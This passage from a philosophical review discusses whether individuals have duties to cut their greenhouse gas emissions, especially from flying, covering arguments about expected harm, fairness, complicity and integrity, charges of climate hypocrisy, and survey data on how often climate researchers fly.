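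Expected harm is a reason against flying, but it does not settle whether a particular flight is wrong. Hiller concludes only that people who fly to conferences have some obligation to consider whether the benefits outweigh the harm. A scientist whose talk has a real chance of improving climate policy might easily do more than $185 of good. Broome is stricter with most travellers, because a flight usually benefits the passenger and harms someone else. Broome thinks justice generally forbids harming others for one's own benefit, even when the benefit is larger than the harm.

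### When one booking changes how many planes fly

The table assumes that one passenger causes one tonne of emissions, which is that passenger's share of the whole plane's emissions. But a plane burns nearly as much fuel with one seat empty, so an extra passenger on a scheduled flight adds very little. A booking can cause anything like a tonne of emissions only if it affects how many flights the airline runs.

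Any such effect occurs only at a threshold, and Kagan (2011) calls these triggering cases. Suppose an airline changes its capacity only once every N bookings, and then by N seats. A customer who does not know how close the airline is to its next change has a 1/N chance of triggering it, so the expected change in capacity is (1/N) × N = 1 seat. If the airline adds a 200-seat service that emits 200 tonnes, each booking has a 1/200 chance of causing 200 tonnes. That is one expected tonne, or $185 of expected harm, as before.

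Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that slack in real supply chains can make the chance much lower than 1/N. Airlines expect some empty seats, and they may keep a poorly selling service to avoid losing a landing slot at a busy airport. If a booking has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding a 200-seat service, its expected emissions are 0.02 tonnes and its expected harm is $3.70.

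But slack cannot reduce every booking's chance if capacity still follows demand in the long run. Suppose an airline adds five 200-seat services as its bookings grow by 1,000. The average chance that a booking leads to a new service is then 1 in 200, however much slack there is. If most of those bookings had a much smaller chance, a few must have had a much larger one. A traveller who cannot tell which kind theirs is should use the average. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, argues that the objection requires special information about the slack, which would have to give a customer more reason than the averages do to think the next threshold is far away. Few passengers know this much about an airline's planning.

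Chappell makes a different reply in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). The objection is supposed to show that individuals who judge acts by their consequences will fail to do what they collectively ought to do. Chappell answers that the best reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to the group. For example, if an airline has enough slack to absorb 1,000 cancellations, 500 people who cancel together achieve no more than one person does. This removes the conflict between what one person should do and what those 500 should do, but it does not show that any passenger's chance is as high as 1/N.

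Budolfson's objection is about how airlines behave. If a government pays an airline to fly a fixed timetable whatever the demand, a booking has almost no effect on emissions. On ordinary routes, when one traveller stays at home, the airline may cut the fare and sell the seat to someone else, so 100 people who give up flying will usually reduce the number of passengers by fewer than 100. The expected emissions from a booking are therefore probably somewhat less than the passenger's share of the flight's emissions, but unlikely to be close to zero on a route where airlines respond to demand.

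Booking a flight might change emissions without changing how much harm they do. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre suggests that transatlantic flights may differ from factory farming in this way, because no single flight triggers any harm. The philosopher Bernward Gesang argues that it may be impossible, not merely unlikely, for a small emission to make a difference. Gesang borrows Julia Nefsky's example of a voltmeter with a margin of error of one kilovolt. If someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, Nefsky thinks we cannot say that the last increase made the meter show a new reading, because other factors probably did. Nye replies that an increase that probably made no difference may still have had a small chance of making one, which is enough for calculating expected harm.

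### Breathing, staying at home and offsetting

Bakshi raises several objections to Broome, arguing that the same reasoning would condemn obviously innocent acts. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so if everyone has to avoid expected harm, it seems that we should all skip a breath whenever doing so wouldn't affect us.

Breathing is usually considered harmless because the carbon we breathe out comes from food, and plants took it out of the air not long before. Bakshi thinks Broome cannot use this explanation because Broome's argument considers only expected harm, but the explanation is about expected harm. The social cost of carbon measures the effect of adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and breathing returns what the crops removed. Breathing still disturbs the weather, but this does no harm in expectation.

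The objection would be weak even if breathing did add new carbon dioxide. At about 20,000 breaths a day and $185 a tonne, one breath would do about a thousandth of a cent of expected harm. The effort of remembering to skip it would probably outweigh that harm. Bakshi can stipulate that skipping it takes no effort, but then it is no longer obvious that there is no reason to skip it.

Bakshi also argues that Broome's reasoning is unstable because it condemns staying at home as well as driving. Someone who does not go for a drive will do something else, which will also change the weather in unknowable ways and so, Bakshi says, do expected harm. This would be a good objection to an argument from chaos alone, because driving and staying at home would both have large unknown effects and there would be no reason to prefer either. But Broome's argument also relies on the effect of carbon dioxide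 on the climate, and driving emits more of it. Bakshi assumes that staying at home does net expected harm, but its unknowable effects on the weather give no reason to think so.

The objection about offsets is stronger. Offsetting an emission means paying to remove an equal amount of greenhouse gas from the atmosphere or to prevent an equal amount from entering it. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome claimed that people who successfully offset all their emissions do no harm by them. If the atmosphere is chaotic, this cannot be right, because the flight will still change the weather and kill people who would otherwise have lived, and planting trees to offset it will change the weather again.

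Tim Campbell makes the same criticism in Roussos and Bowman's volume but also suggests a repair. Campbell imagines people trapped in a tank of water, with their heads barely above the surface. Anyone who adds or removes water makes waves, which drown some people and save others. Adding a litre and removing a litre may therefore still harm someone, but it does not change the water level or, as a result, the expected number of deaths. Broome could say that people's duty is to avoid imposing risk rather than to avoid doing harm, and that offsetting fulfils this duty.

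Bakshi would reply that offsetting cannot change the expected harm of a flight that has already taken place. That is true of the flight considered alone, but a traveller who flies with an offset may cause no more expected harm in total than one who doesn't fly. Timing is still a problem for Campbell's repair. If the trees take decades to absorb the gas, people who are already old bear some of the risk from the flight and die before the offset can benefit them. Flying with an offset may therefore leave some people with a complaint even when it adds nothing to the expected total harm.

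#### Whether the social cost of carbon applies to one person

Bakshi's last main objection is that Broome assumes what is in dispute by using the social cost of carbon. Economists calculate this figure from much larger emissions than those of a single drive. In one well-known model, for example, they add a billion tonnes of carbon to one version of the future and divide the resulting harm by a billion. Someone who thinks individual emissions are harmless can accept the total harm but deny that dividing it shows the harm done by each tonne.

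The division is easier to defend for expected harm than for actual harm. Let E(k) be the expected harm if people emit k extra tonnes in total. The expected harm of n tonnes is then the sum of what each tonne adds:

E(n) − E(0) = [E(1) − E(0)] + [E(2) − E(1)] + … + [E(n) − E(n − 1)]

If the total on the left side is positive, the terms on the right cannot all be zero. As Broome writes, "only zeros add up to zero". The average term is the total divided by n. Some tonnes may add more than others, but an emitter who has no idea which are theirs should use the average. Hiller similarly defends the average as a reasonable estimate of what one more unit adds when nobody knows where the thresholds are. This reasoning does not show that anyone is responsible for a fixed share of the damage. Bakshi rightly says that claim would need a separate argument.

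Defenders of emergence can still claim that there is no definite fact about what each tonne adds, though this is hard to accept when the harms are deaths. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks what grounds anyone has for claiming that individuals do not cause climate harms. The equation makes such grounds harder to find, because anyone who says that every small emission adds nothing must explain where the expected harm of a billion tonnes comes from.

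The equation also applies to large emitters. If expected harm is roughly proportional to the quantity of gas emitted, an emitter ten times as large causes about ten times as much expected harm, and no one needs to find the exact size at which an emitter stops being innocent.

#### Ignoring very small chances

Bakshi mentions, but does not develop, another response, which is to reject expected value when the probabilities are tiny. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let extremely small chances determine what we do. If the atmosphere is chaotic, though, the flight will almost certainly have large effects, and only the difference between the chances of harm and benefit is tiny. The response works better if harm rises in steps, because one flight then has only a tiny chance of having any effect.

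Ignoring small chances would also weaken the case for political action. Nye puts an American voter's average chance of deciding a presidential election at 1 in 60 million. Suppose one candidate would eliminate the emissions of all 326 million Americans. If each American's emissions take half a year of life, a vote for that candidate saves about 2.7 years of life in expectation. If the candidate would cut emissions by only 1%, the vote saves about ten days, compared with just under four hours for giving up the flight. Expected value therefore supports the view that political action is the more important duty, but it does not support ignoring the flight, since most people can both vote and skip the flight.

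### Joyguzzling without a measurable difference

Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, argue that joyguzzling, or driving for fun, is wrong whether or not one drive does harm. They first consider the possibility that each drive does a very small harm, and compare it to pinching someone's finger for no reason, which is wrong even if it hurts for only a second. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that if tiny harms were enough to create obligations, people would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik answer that we should weigh the harm against the benefit, and that driving for fun is easy to replace with something cleaner.

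Skjerve and Lavik then consider the possibility that harm occurs only when many people act, as with refusing vaccination. One unvaccinated child makes no difference in a community where nearly everyone is vaccinated, but serious harm can follow if too many parents refuse. They distinguish this from a case in which the harm is inevitable, such as eating peanuts on a plane near someone already having a severe allergic reaction. They think climate change is more like vaccination, because nobody can be confident that it is too late to prevent further harm.

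Skjerve and Lavik's main example is a pharmacist who sells two men a large amount of the nasal spray Sudafed, suspecting they will use it to make methamphetamine. If the pharmacist refuses, the men will go to the next shop. The pharmacist does not intend to help them make the drug, selling nasal spray is normal, we can suppose the sale is legal, and refusing would make no difference. Skjerve and Lavik think the sale is still wrong. The case shares all the features that are supposed to excuse joyguzzling, so they conclude that joyguzzling is wrong too.

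However, the pharmacist knowingly supplies people who are planning a crime, and a Sunday driver does not. Skjerve and Lavik say that anyone who appeals to a further difference needs an independent reason to think it matters. There is one here, since many people think it is wrong to help someone carry out a crime even if the criminal could easily get help elsewhere. Vance's 2025 example of the jogger who helps push an occupied car off a cliff avoids this problem, because nobody in it is trying to hurt anyone. But the death there is certain to happen anyway, so the example is less like climate change than the vaccination case is.

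Skjerve and Lavik have a further argument for readers who still think that only the difference made by an act matters. They distinguish autonomous obligations, which a person has when they have sufficient moral reason to follow a norm, from heteronomous obligations, which a person has when their community has sufficient moral reason to enforce the norm through praise, criticism and similar pressure. If one drive is harmless, the driver might have no autonomous obligation to stay at home but could still have a heteronomous one, because a community that enforces a norm is trying to change many acts.

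Skjerve and Lavik note that people who tell their neighbours they are flying to Barcelona for the weekend can currently expect good wishes for the trip. Skjerve and Lavik think this should change, and they cite the Me Too movement as evidence that social norms can change quickly without new laws. They also argue that laws work badly without norms that support them. Corruption, for example, is very hard to stop in a country where most people see nothing wrong with taking part in it.

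This is a good reason to promote a norm against wasteful emissions, but it is less clear that people who fly before the norm exists do anything wrong. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that a new norm could create a requirement, but like Johnson they think no requirement exists until then. Skjerve and Lavik can answer that somebody has to start criticising wasteful emissions before a norm can develop. They would then need to explain how that criticism could be fair to the first people criticised.

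## Reasons to cut emissions that do not depend on harm

Someone who sneaks into a theatre without paying may harm nobody, and may even improve the evening for others by applauding, but is still being unfair to the people who bought tickets. Cullity (2015), in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, uses this case to show that an act can be wrong because of how it relates to what other people are doing, even if it does no harm. If emissions can be wrong in a similar way, people may have a duty to cut them even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right that one drive hurts no one.

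### A fair share of the carbon budget

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon that humanity can emit while keeping warming below some limit. Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, cites estimates that a budget of a trillion tonnes would give about a 50% chance of staying below 2°C. People had already emitted half of that. Divided equally among the roughly seven billion people then alive, the rest came to about 71 tonnes each, with nothing left for later generations. The average person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was on course to emit another 126 tonnes. (These are tonnes of carbon, each of which makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

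A tonne of emissions uses up the same amount of the carbon budget whether or not the law limits emissions yet. High emitters who wait for the law before cutting therefore leave less for everyone who will have to live under it. In theory, a later scheme could require them to make up for the excess by emitting less. But some of them will have died by then, and rich countries are unlikely to accept the very low or negative allowances this would require. Johnson holds that there is no obligation to cut emissions before there is an agreement. Maltais replies that people can sometimes do their fair share of a future scheme only by starting before it exists.

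However, Maltais thinks this argument fails in practice because governments will probably not enforce a safe budget. If they never do, high emitters take nothing from anyone else's allowance, because nobody will have one. The reasons for pessimism include the number of countries that have to cooperate, the power of the fossil fuel industry, and the long delay between paying for cuts and benefiting from them. Protecting the ozone layer was easier, partly because the United States had strong reasons to act even if other countries did not.

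This objection awkwardly implies that emitters owe less when governments do less. It also treats the budget as all or nothing. If governments miss 2°C but later enforce a limit of 2.5°C, today's emissions will have used up part of that larger budget too. The fair-share argument fails completely only if governments never enforce any limit, and Maltais's evidence does not show that they never will.

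### Joining other people's restraint

Fairness can also require people to join an effort that is already under way. A villager who leaves others to dig a well and then drinks the water is free riding. Cullity describes a related case in which eight people on a beach could row out together to save a drowning swimmer. If seven go and the eighth stays behind, the swimmer still survives, and the eighth gets no benefit from the rescue. But the eighth has either treated the swimmer's life as unimportant or unfairly left the work to the others.

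Both cases depend on a collective effort that one can join. If nobody else gets into the lifeboat, the rower only goes round in a circle. Cullity thinks a person who cuts their emissions is in a similar position, because the world as a whole is not containing its emissions.

People can join smaller efforts, since some already live carbon-neutral lives, adding no greenhouse gas overall. A small effort can still help, just as one lifeboat can save some people in a disaster that calls for many. But Cullity doubts that high emitters are free riding on this group. Refusing to contribute to a shared benefit is unfair only if one's own benefit is larger than the contribution, and wealthy people probably gain little from strangers' voluntary cuts.

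The lifeboat comparison avoids this problem because the people who benefit are the vulnerable, not the rowers. Suppose a very long human chain is passing rubble away from a trapped person. One more person makes no significant difference, but refusing to help is unfair to everyone in the chain. Each person's duty also does not shrink as the group grows. If twenty swimmers can save someone by taking turns, each should be willing to swim as far as is safe, not just a twentieth of that distance.

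Cullity finds this the most serious argument for an individual duty but cannot show that it succeeds. The argument requires weighing what the group's restraint achieves, and how directly, against the burden on each member, and Cullity knows no way to do that. The burden need not be heavy, since Cullity cites a price of $550 for offsetting 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Offsetting at that price makes the duty easier to defend, but it also lets a traveller fulfil the duty by flying and paying for the offset.

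### What a group's wrong implies for its members

People can also do wrong by joining a bad effort. Suppose a gang drags someone into a building to assault him and asks you to guard the door, and you agree. The police never come, and someone else would have stood there if you had refused. You made no difference, but Cullity thinks the victim can still demand to know why you joined in.

Emitters are not much like the guard, who is ready to help the gang by shouting a warning, because emitters do not coordinate their actions in order to warm the planet. Business partners who carelessly poison a water supply with their waste also do wrong as a group, but they are running a business together, and the world's emitters are not. Someone who joins a mob does wrong even though the mob has no leader or plan. According to Cullity, this is because the person sides with the violence, which a driver does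 not do.

A critic could answer that it is enough to perform an act knowing that acts of its kind add up to serious harm. Cullity sees no reason to accept this. Cullity explains the apparent example of littering by fairness, because litterers exploit a norm that other people keep up. Vance's jogger, who helps push an occupied car off a cliff for the exercise, is harder to explain, since the jogger does not want anyone to die. Still, pushing one car together is much more of a joint act than driving separate cars on different continents.

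*My Emissions Make No Difference* (Sandberg 2011) attributes the wrong to drivers and flyers as a group. If two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal, neither person makes a difference alone, but the pair does. In Sandberg's view, drivers and flyers likewise have a collective obligation to change their ways, although a typical driver or flyer does nothing wrong. Many philosophers object that people with no common goal and no way of deciding together cannot have obligations as a group. Sandberg replies that drivers and flyers ought to create a way of deciding together, and that a collective obligation to cut emissions best explains why.

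A member who can get the group to act therefore has a duty to organise it, which is different from a duty not to fly. Cullity similarly says that if the bystanders fail to launch the lifeboat, anyone who could have brought them together but did not try has acted wrongly. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* goes further, using Cripps's account of collective responsibility to support an individual duty to cut emissions. That duty needs a further argument, because people can also help to end a shared harm by campaigning, which is mainly what Cripps recommends.

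Some people assign individuals responsibility for a group's emissions by dividing the total among its members. Websites that calculate flight emissions do this. According to Sandberg, a return flight between Stockholm and Paris emits about 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which the websites assign each passenger about 250 kilograms. Sandberg objects to this principle, using a case from the philosopher Donald Regan. Saving 100 trapped miners takes four rescuers. Three are already there, and someone else will join them if you don't. You could instead save ten other miners by yourself. If rescuers share the credit equally, you get credit for at least 20 lives by joining and only ten by leaving. This suggests that you should join, but then the ten other miners die needlessly. If a passenger's share of a flight's emissions matters, it matters only as a guide to expected harm.

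### Contributing for no good reason

A simpler argument, which needs no theory of groups, is that an act is wrong if there is a significant moral reason against it and no sufficient moral reason for it. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong do not deny that there is some moral reason against joyguzzling, only that there is a moral requirement not to do it. On this principle, the step from a reason to a requirement is small, because joyguzzling has almost nothing in its favour. Leaving the lights on in an empty room is a more ordinary example of the same kind.

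However, the weighing principle supplies no reasons of its own. If a drive does no harm, even in expectation, and involves no unfairness or complicity, there is nothing to weigh against the fun. One reply is that it makes sense to praise people who make great efforts to cut their emissions, which would be silly if they had only a trivial reason to do it. But people can deserve praise for things they were not required to do, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Giving a kidney may be optional because it is a large sacrifice, whereas skipping a joyride involves hardly any. The argument therefore works best where restraint is easy and there is already some other reason for it.

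The principle can also help people notice when they are making excuses. A traveller who decides that a funeral justifies a flight across a continent should see a career opportunity as a weaker justification, a holiday as weaker still, and a trip they could make by train as the weakest. Someone who finds every trip justified is probably not weighing the reasons honestly. A scientist who flies to argue for a climate law has a serious purpose, so that flight is not frivolous unless a video call would have worked just as well.

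### Integrity and example

In 2010 the philosopher Marion Hourdequin argued that people who have the political duty Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong accept also have a reason, based on integrity, to cut their own emissions. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, develops the argument as follows:

1. People have a duty to work towards a political solution to climate change.
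2. People ought to live with integrity.
3. Someone with that duty who lives with integrity will also cut their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect.
4. So people have a duty to cut their own emissions, with the same exception.

Integrity here means holding to one's convictions and acting in line with them. The duties in (1) and (4) are prima facie, so stronger reasons can override them. Hedberg thinks it is permissible for Al Gore, the former US vice president, to fly to give talks on climate change, because the talks might prevent far more emissions than the flights cause. The same reasoning would probably justify a scientist's flight to a policy meeting, but not a flight for a beach holiday.

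Hourdequin compares a wasteful climate activist to a plantation owner who campaigns against slavery while keeping slaves. But keeping slaves is a terrible wrong whatever the owner's political views. If a flight wrongs nobody, the activist's case lacks what makes the owner's so bad. Whether flying conflicts with the activist's commitments also depends on what those commitments are, since someone can consistently campaign for a tax on flights and still take them.

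Hedberg defends the value of integrity with an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. An old woman in Nazi Germany speaks out against a new law persecuting Jews, although she will suffer for it and expects to change nothing. Her protest seems admirable, and integrity would explain why. The example shows that acting on one's convictions can be worthwhile even when it has no effect, but it does not show that everyone must do so. The woman's protest is also closer to campaigning than to giving up a private pleasure.

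Hedberg adds that visible restraint shows other people that advocates are serious, a claim about effects that experiments can test. Hourdequin and Johnson disagree about how large those effects are. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson accepts an obligation to make limited cuts in support of organising, but not to cut all the way to a sustainable level. In a 2011 reply, Hourdequin maintains that personal cuts can do more. People communicate with others by making them, and this can help solve a collective action problem, because such problems are much easier to solve among people who are inclined to cooperate and who trust others to do so too.

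Suppose one of ten emitters holds back whatever the others do, a second will hold back if at least one other does, a third if at least two others do, and so on. The first emitter's restraint then leads all the others to hold back. With the payoffs used earlier for ten emitters, everyone's payoff rises from −7 to 0. But if the second emitter also waits for two others, the first one's restraint achieves nothing.

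Sandberg doubts that typical drivers and flyers can start such a chain. People tend to overestimate their influence, and someone who wants others to emit less would do better to talk to them than to cut back quietly. The philosopher Dale Jamieson recommends "green virtues" such as temperance, which people practise without calculating the effects. Calculation, he argues, gives everyone an excuse to wait for everyone else. Maltais points out that Jamieson makes an exception for cases where too few people will cooperate whatever one does, and Maltais thinks climate change may be such a case.

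### The case for changing institutions

Even a very successful role model might not achieve enough. *Climate Change and Structural Emissions* (Aufrecht 2011) cites an estimate that US emissions would fall by 11% if everyone in the country made changes such as driving less and insulating their homes. They would have to fall by 75% to match the world average per person. A study led by Timothy Gutowski gives one reason for the gap. It counted government services such as roads and police as part of each person's energy use, and found that no American way of life, including those of a homeless person and a Buddhist monk, used less than 120 gigajoules in 1997. The American average was 350 gigajoules and the world average was 64.

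Aufrecht concludes that people should prioritise changing the structures they live in, such as the design of cities and the price of fuel. Someone who lives far from work and has no bus cannot do much about commuting. Working to change structures can also conflict with reducing one's own impact. Suppose a campaigner is working through the night to get polystyrene takeaway boxes banned and has no time to cook. Aufrecht's approach would favour ordering a takeaway, even if it comes in a polystyrene box.

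This argument is about priorities, and Aufrecht agrees that people should also cut their emissions where they can. Going from 350 gigajoules to 120 would cut energy use by about two-thirds, although few people would want to live like the monk. People depend on roads and police, but that does not require them to fly away for the weekend. A scientist whose career depends on going to distant conferences has a better excuse for flying, and also a reason to press universities to change what they reward.

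Maltais also favours political action but demands less of it than Johnson or Sinnott-Armstrong do. Since governments will probably not act in time, Maltais thinks people in general have no duty to spend much of their lives campaigning or to make burdensome cuts. They should make cuts that require little or no sacrifice, and they should at least vote for the parties with the best climate policies. Voting is easy, even though one vote has very little effect. Those parties' expensive policies take effect only if enough other people vote for them, and then it is fair to ask everyone to pay.

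Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, objects that people who excuse emissions because they are futile "can't have it both ways", because one vote or one more protester rarely changes anything either. Voting well also takes more than a few minutes. In a 2009 survey, only 24% of Americans knew what cap and trade was, even though Congress was then considering this system of tradable emission permits. Freiman argues that the usual moral reasons for voting also apply to cutting emissions. If it is unfair to enjoy good government without helping to choose it, it is also unfair to enjoy cleaner air without helping to provide it.

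Budolfson defends the distinction with a story about a stampede. Anyone who stops running will be trampled to death, but everyone has a button, and the stampede will end peacefully if more than half the people press theirs. It seems that people must press their buttons but need not stop running. Freiman replies that even the duty to press is doubtful if pressing takes all Saturday and is as unlikely to change the outcome as one vote in a presidential election. Another weakness of the story is that stopping would be fatal. The story may excuse people who cannot live without emitting, but not those who could safely give up a holiday flight.

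Appealing to rights does not avoid the difficulty either. In *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change*, Galvin and Harris (2014) consider the philosopher Thomas Pogge's argument that people in rich countries violate the rights of the world's poor. They agree that institutions matter. For example, the European Commission proposed dropping planned curbs on high-carbon fuels after Canada and the United States objected, a decision no individual driver made. But they conclude that one person's lack of influence undermines the rights argument.

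An argument from expected value answers Freiman's objection, but only by supporting both the duty to cut personal emissions and the duty to act politically. *Determining the Extent and Dimensions of Individual Climate Responsibility* concludes that the two are equally important. That is not obvious, because one may do far more good than the other.

### How the arguments change with size

Most of these arguments are about ordinary people, and some of them change considerably when the emitter is larger.

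| Argument | As the party gets larger | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Taking more than a fair share of a budget | Stronger | Its excess leaves noticeably less for others |
| Leaving restraint to others | About the same | The unfairness depends on whether there is an effort to join |
| Taking part in a group's wrong | Stronger | The harm is less likely to happen without it |
| Contributing for no good reason | Weaker | Its activities usually serve many people |
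| Integrity | About the same | It depends on what the party is committed to |
| Setting an example | Stronger | More people notice and respond |
| Being limited by existing institutions | Weaker | It has more power to change them |
| The duty to seek better institutions | Stronger | Its efforts are more likely to succeed |

A country of a billion people has a claim to more of the emissions budget than a country of a million, so a party's size alone does not show that it takes too much. Large parties also sometimes say that their emissions make no difference. Montana argued in court that the climate would be no better if the state stopped producing carbon dioxide altogether, but it lost the case in 2023.

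In comparing individuals with nations, Cullity argues that a nation treats others unfairly if it leaves the work of limiting emissions to them, because nations make decisions and an international effort is already under way. Fairness requires a nation only to contribute its share of the effort that others are actually making. But Cullity thinks nations also have a duty to lead, because a nation's actions are much more likely than an individual's to affect what others do.

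A large organisation also differs from the world's drivers in that it can act as a group. If its conduct is reckless, the people who run it are in the same position as the partners whose business poisoned the water supply. They cannot use Cullity's excuse that there is no group agent whose wrongdoing they could share. Maltais's minimal duty to vote would also be too little for them, since Maltais recognises special responsibilities for people who can influence public policy.

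## Whether climate advocates who fly are hypocrites

The lifestyle hypocrisy charge is that climate advocates do not practice what they preach. This is different from the complaint that their flights do harm or use more than a fair share of a carbon budget. Even if the charge is true, it is not evidence about the climate, since carbon dioxide warms the planet regardless of how climate scientists travel.

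### Who makes the charge

Valentin Beck (2023), in *Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity*, traces the charge back at least to 1993, when the American radio host Rush Limbaugh accused Al Gore, then the US vice president, of hypocrisy about his own consumption. A bigger attack came in 2007, as Gunster and colleagues (2018) recount in *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?* Less than a day after Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award, a free-market group in Tennessee announced that the gas and electricity bills for his mansion were more than twenty times the US average. The film ends by asking viewers whether they are ready to change the way they live, which made it easy for the group to accuse Gore of hypocrisy.

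Critics have also attacked advocates over much smaller things. Bill McKibben, who campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares, reported that hired photographers followed him and published pictures of him with plastic shopping bags. Commentators have mocked students in the Fridays for Future movement for travelling in vehicles that burn fossil fuel. Greta Thunberg, the movement's best-known member, crossed the Atlantic in a sailing boat instead of flying. She also said she was not telling anyone else what to do, as Borenstein (2019) reported in *Climate scientists try to cut their own carbon footprints*. This left her critics little to criticise, but her two crossings took about four weeks, and a commentator in The Daily Climate's *To fly or not to fly?* thought she should spend the next four weeks rallying supporters instead.

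Gunster and colleagues find that newspaper stories about hypocritical lifestyles nearly always follow the same pattern. The writer portrays the advocate as mainly lecturing individuals about their behaviour, even if the advocate mainly wants new policies. The writer then picks out something most readers could not afford and presents it as a free choice, preferably one made for pleasure. The British tabloid *The Sun*, for example, ran a story about Prince Charles flying by helicopter to a sporting event.

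Supporters of climate action talk about hypocrisy too, as well as its opponents. Gunster and colleagues collected 892 items that linked hypocrisy to climate change, published between January 2005 and August 2015 in twelve newspapers in Canada, Australia, Britain and the United States. More of these items argued for stronger climate action than against it. We cannot infer from this how often the average reader meets each kind, because Gunster and colleagues mostly chose the newspapers that mentioned climate hypocrisy most. One of them was *The Guardian*, which campaigns for climate action. The search also missed any article that made the accusation without using the word.

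Opponents and supporters of climate action use the charge of hypocrisy differently. Opponents try to provoke outrage at individual advocates, or argue that governments will always be hypocrites about the climate and that nobody should expect anything from them. Supporters use the charge to demand that governments keep their promises. In 2017, McKibben called the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau a "stunning hypocrite" for praising climate action while Canada kept extracting fossil fuels for export. Some supporters also discuss their own inconsistencies to show how hard it is for anyone to avoid them in an economy that runs on fossil fuels.

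### How much climate researchers fly

*Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) reports a large international survey that critics of climate scientists were quick to quote. The team, led by environmental psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh, emailed about 10,000 academics at 30 universities in August 2017 and also recruited people through Future Earth, a network of environmental scientists. They received 1,408 replies from 59 countries, although nearly three-quarters came from the Netherlands, Britain and Australia. They compared 219 people for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work with about 830 for whom it was no part.

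Climate researchers take two or three work flights a year and other researchers take two, according to *Corrigendum to "Use of aviation by climate change researchers"* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2021). It corrected the originally published figures of five and four, which Axios' *Climate scientists are frequent flyers* (2020) had repeated.

| Typical work flights a year | Climate researchers, first published | Climate researchers, corrected | Others, first published | Others, corrected |
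|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the country | 1 | fewer than 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Within the continent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Between continents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 to 3 | 4 | 2 |

The mistake seems to have come from the answer scale. Respondents chose from seven answers rather than writing down a number of flights, and a chart in the paper numbered those answers from 0 to 6. "Never" was 0, "less than once a year" was 1, "once a year" was 2, and so on. Someone who read these codes as numbers of flights would get exactly the figures first published.

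In the corrected figures, the whole gap comes from domestic flights, which the typical climate researcher takes less than once a year. The totals are also rough, because they add the medians for three kinds of flight, and that sum need not equal the median total. Climate researchers did report significantly more domestic and intercontinental work flights on average, which is better evidence of a difference. They probably fly somewhat more for work, but by well under one flight a year on these figures. Even this is uncertain, because only 14% of the people contacted replied, and recruiting through an international network may have brought in climate researchers who travel more than most.

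Spiked's *Climate experts want flights for me, but not for thee* (20 October 2020) argued that climate experts want to limit other people's travel but not their own. It used the uncorrected figures, which Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* (2020) carried until 9 November. The correction shrinks the gap but does not reverse it, so a critic could still make the same accusation. The survey cannot show whether the accusation is fair, because it did not cover whether the people who flew had ever told anyone else not to.

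Fieldwork explains only part of the difference. About 65% of the climate researchers did fieldwork, compared with 41% of the others, but Whitmarsh and colleagues found that the climate researchers flew abroad more even after accounting for this. Seniority mattered much more than subject. In a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with flying when the others are held constant, the standardised coefficient was 0.42 for being a professor, 0.36 for flying a lot in one's free time, and only 0.09 for having climate change as a major part of one's job. Worry about climate change made no significant difference.

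Climate researchers were also more likely to act on the emissions from their work travel. In the previous year, 29% of them had decided against travelling to a work event because of the emissions, compared with 5% of other researchers. About 38% had chosen another means of transport for the same reason, compared with 17%, and 44% bought carbon offsets for work flights at least occasionally, compared with 26%. These figures are self-reported, and climate researchers have more reason to want to look careful. Even so, about 70% of them had not turned down any trip because of its emissions.

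Whitmarsh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 362 researchers read about aviation's environmental damage, its injustice, or an unrelated topic. Reading about aviation's impacts increased people's intention to fly less and their support for workplace limits, especially among those who already cared about the environment. But the survey suggests that such intentions often do not last under the ordinary pressures of an academic career. Climate researchers already know about these impacts, yet they fly at least as much as their colleagues.

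### Scientists who stopped flying or cut back

Kevin Anderson, a professor of energy and climate change at the University of Manchester, gave up flying in 2004. He had concluded from his research that aviation could not keep growing if the world was to stay below 2°C of warming, and he thought people would find this more credible if he acted on it. Anderson (2017) also argues that when wealthy people fly, poorer people have to emit less, because the remaining carbon budget is so small.

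The argument about poorer people is open to Maltais's objection that governments will probably not enforce a safe budget. Anderson's argument about credibility depends on how audiences respond to what scientists do, not on a budget.

Anderson's most original argument is that slow travel cuts emissions mainly by making people travel less, because trips they call essential start to seem less so. In *Hypocrites in the air* (2013), published by Resilience, he imagines British academics having to share a small Fiat to a conference in Venice, and suspects that by Dover the conference will seem much less essential. Anderson himself took the train to Shanghai and back in 2011, about ten days each way, and wrote most of a difficult paper on the return journey. He also points out that business people, pop stars and footballers, like climate experts, say their own trips deserve an exception, and that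 emissions do not fall if everyone gets one.

The tourism researchers James Higham and Xavier Font make a similar charge against academics, including those in their own field. They argue that academics excuse their flights by pointing to worthy causes and avoid seeing the emissions as their personal responsibility. Tourism researchers have less excuse than most, because they know the industry well.

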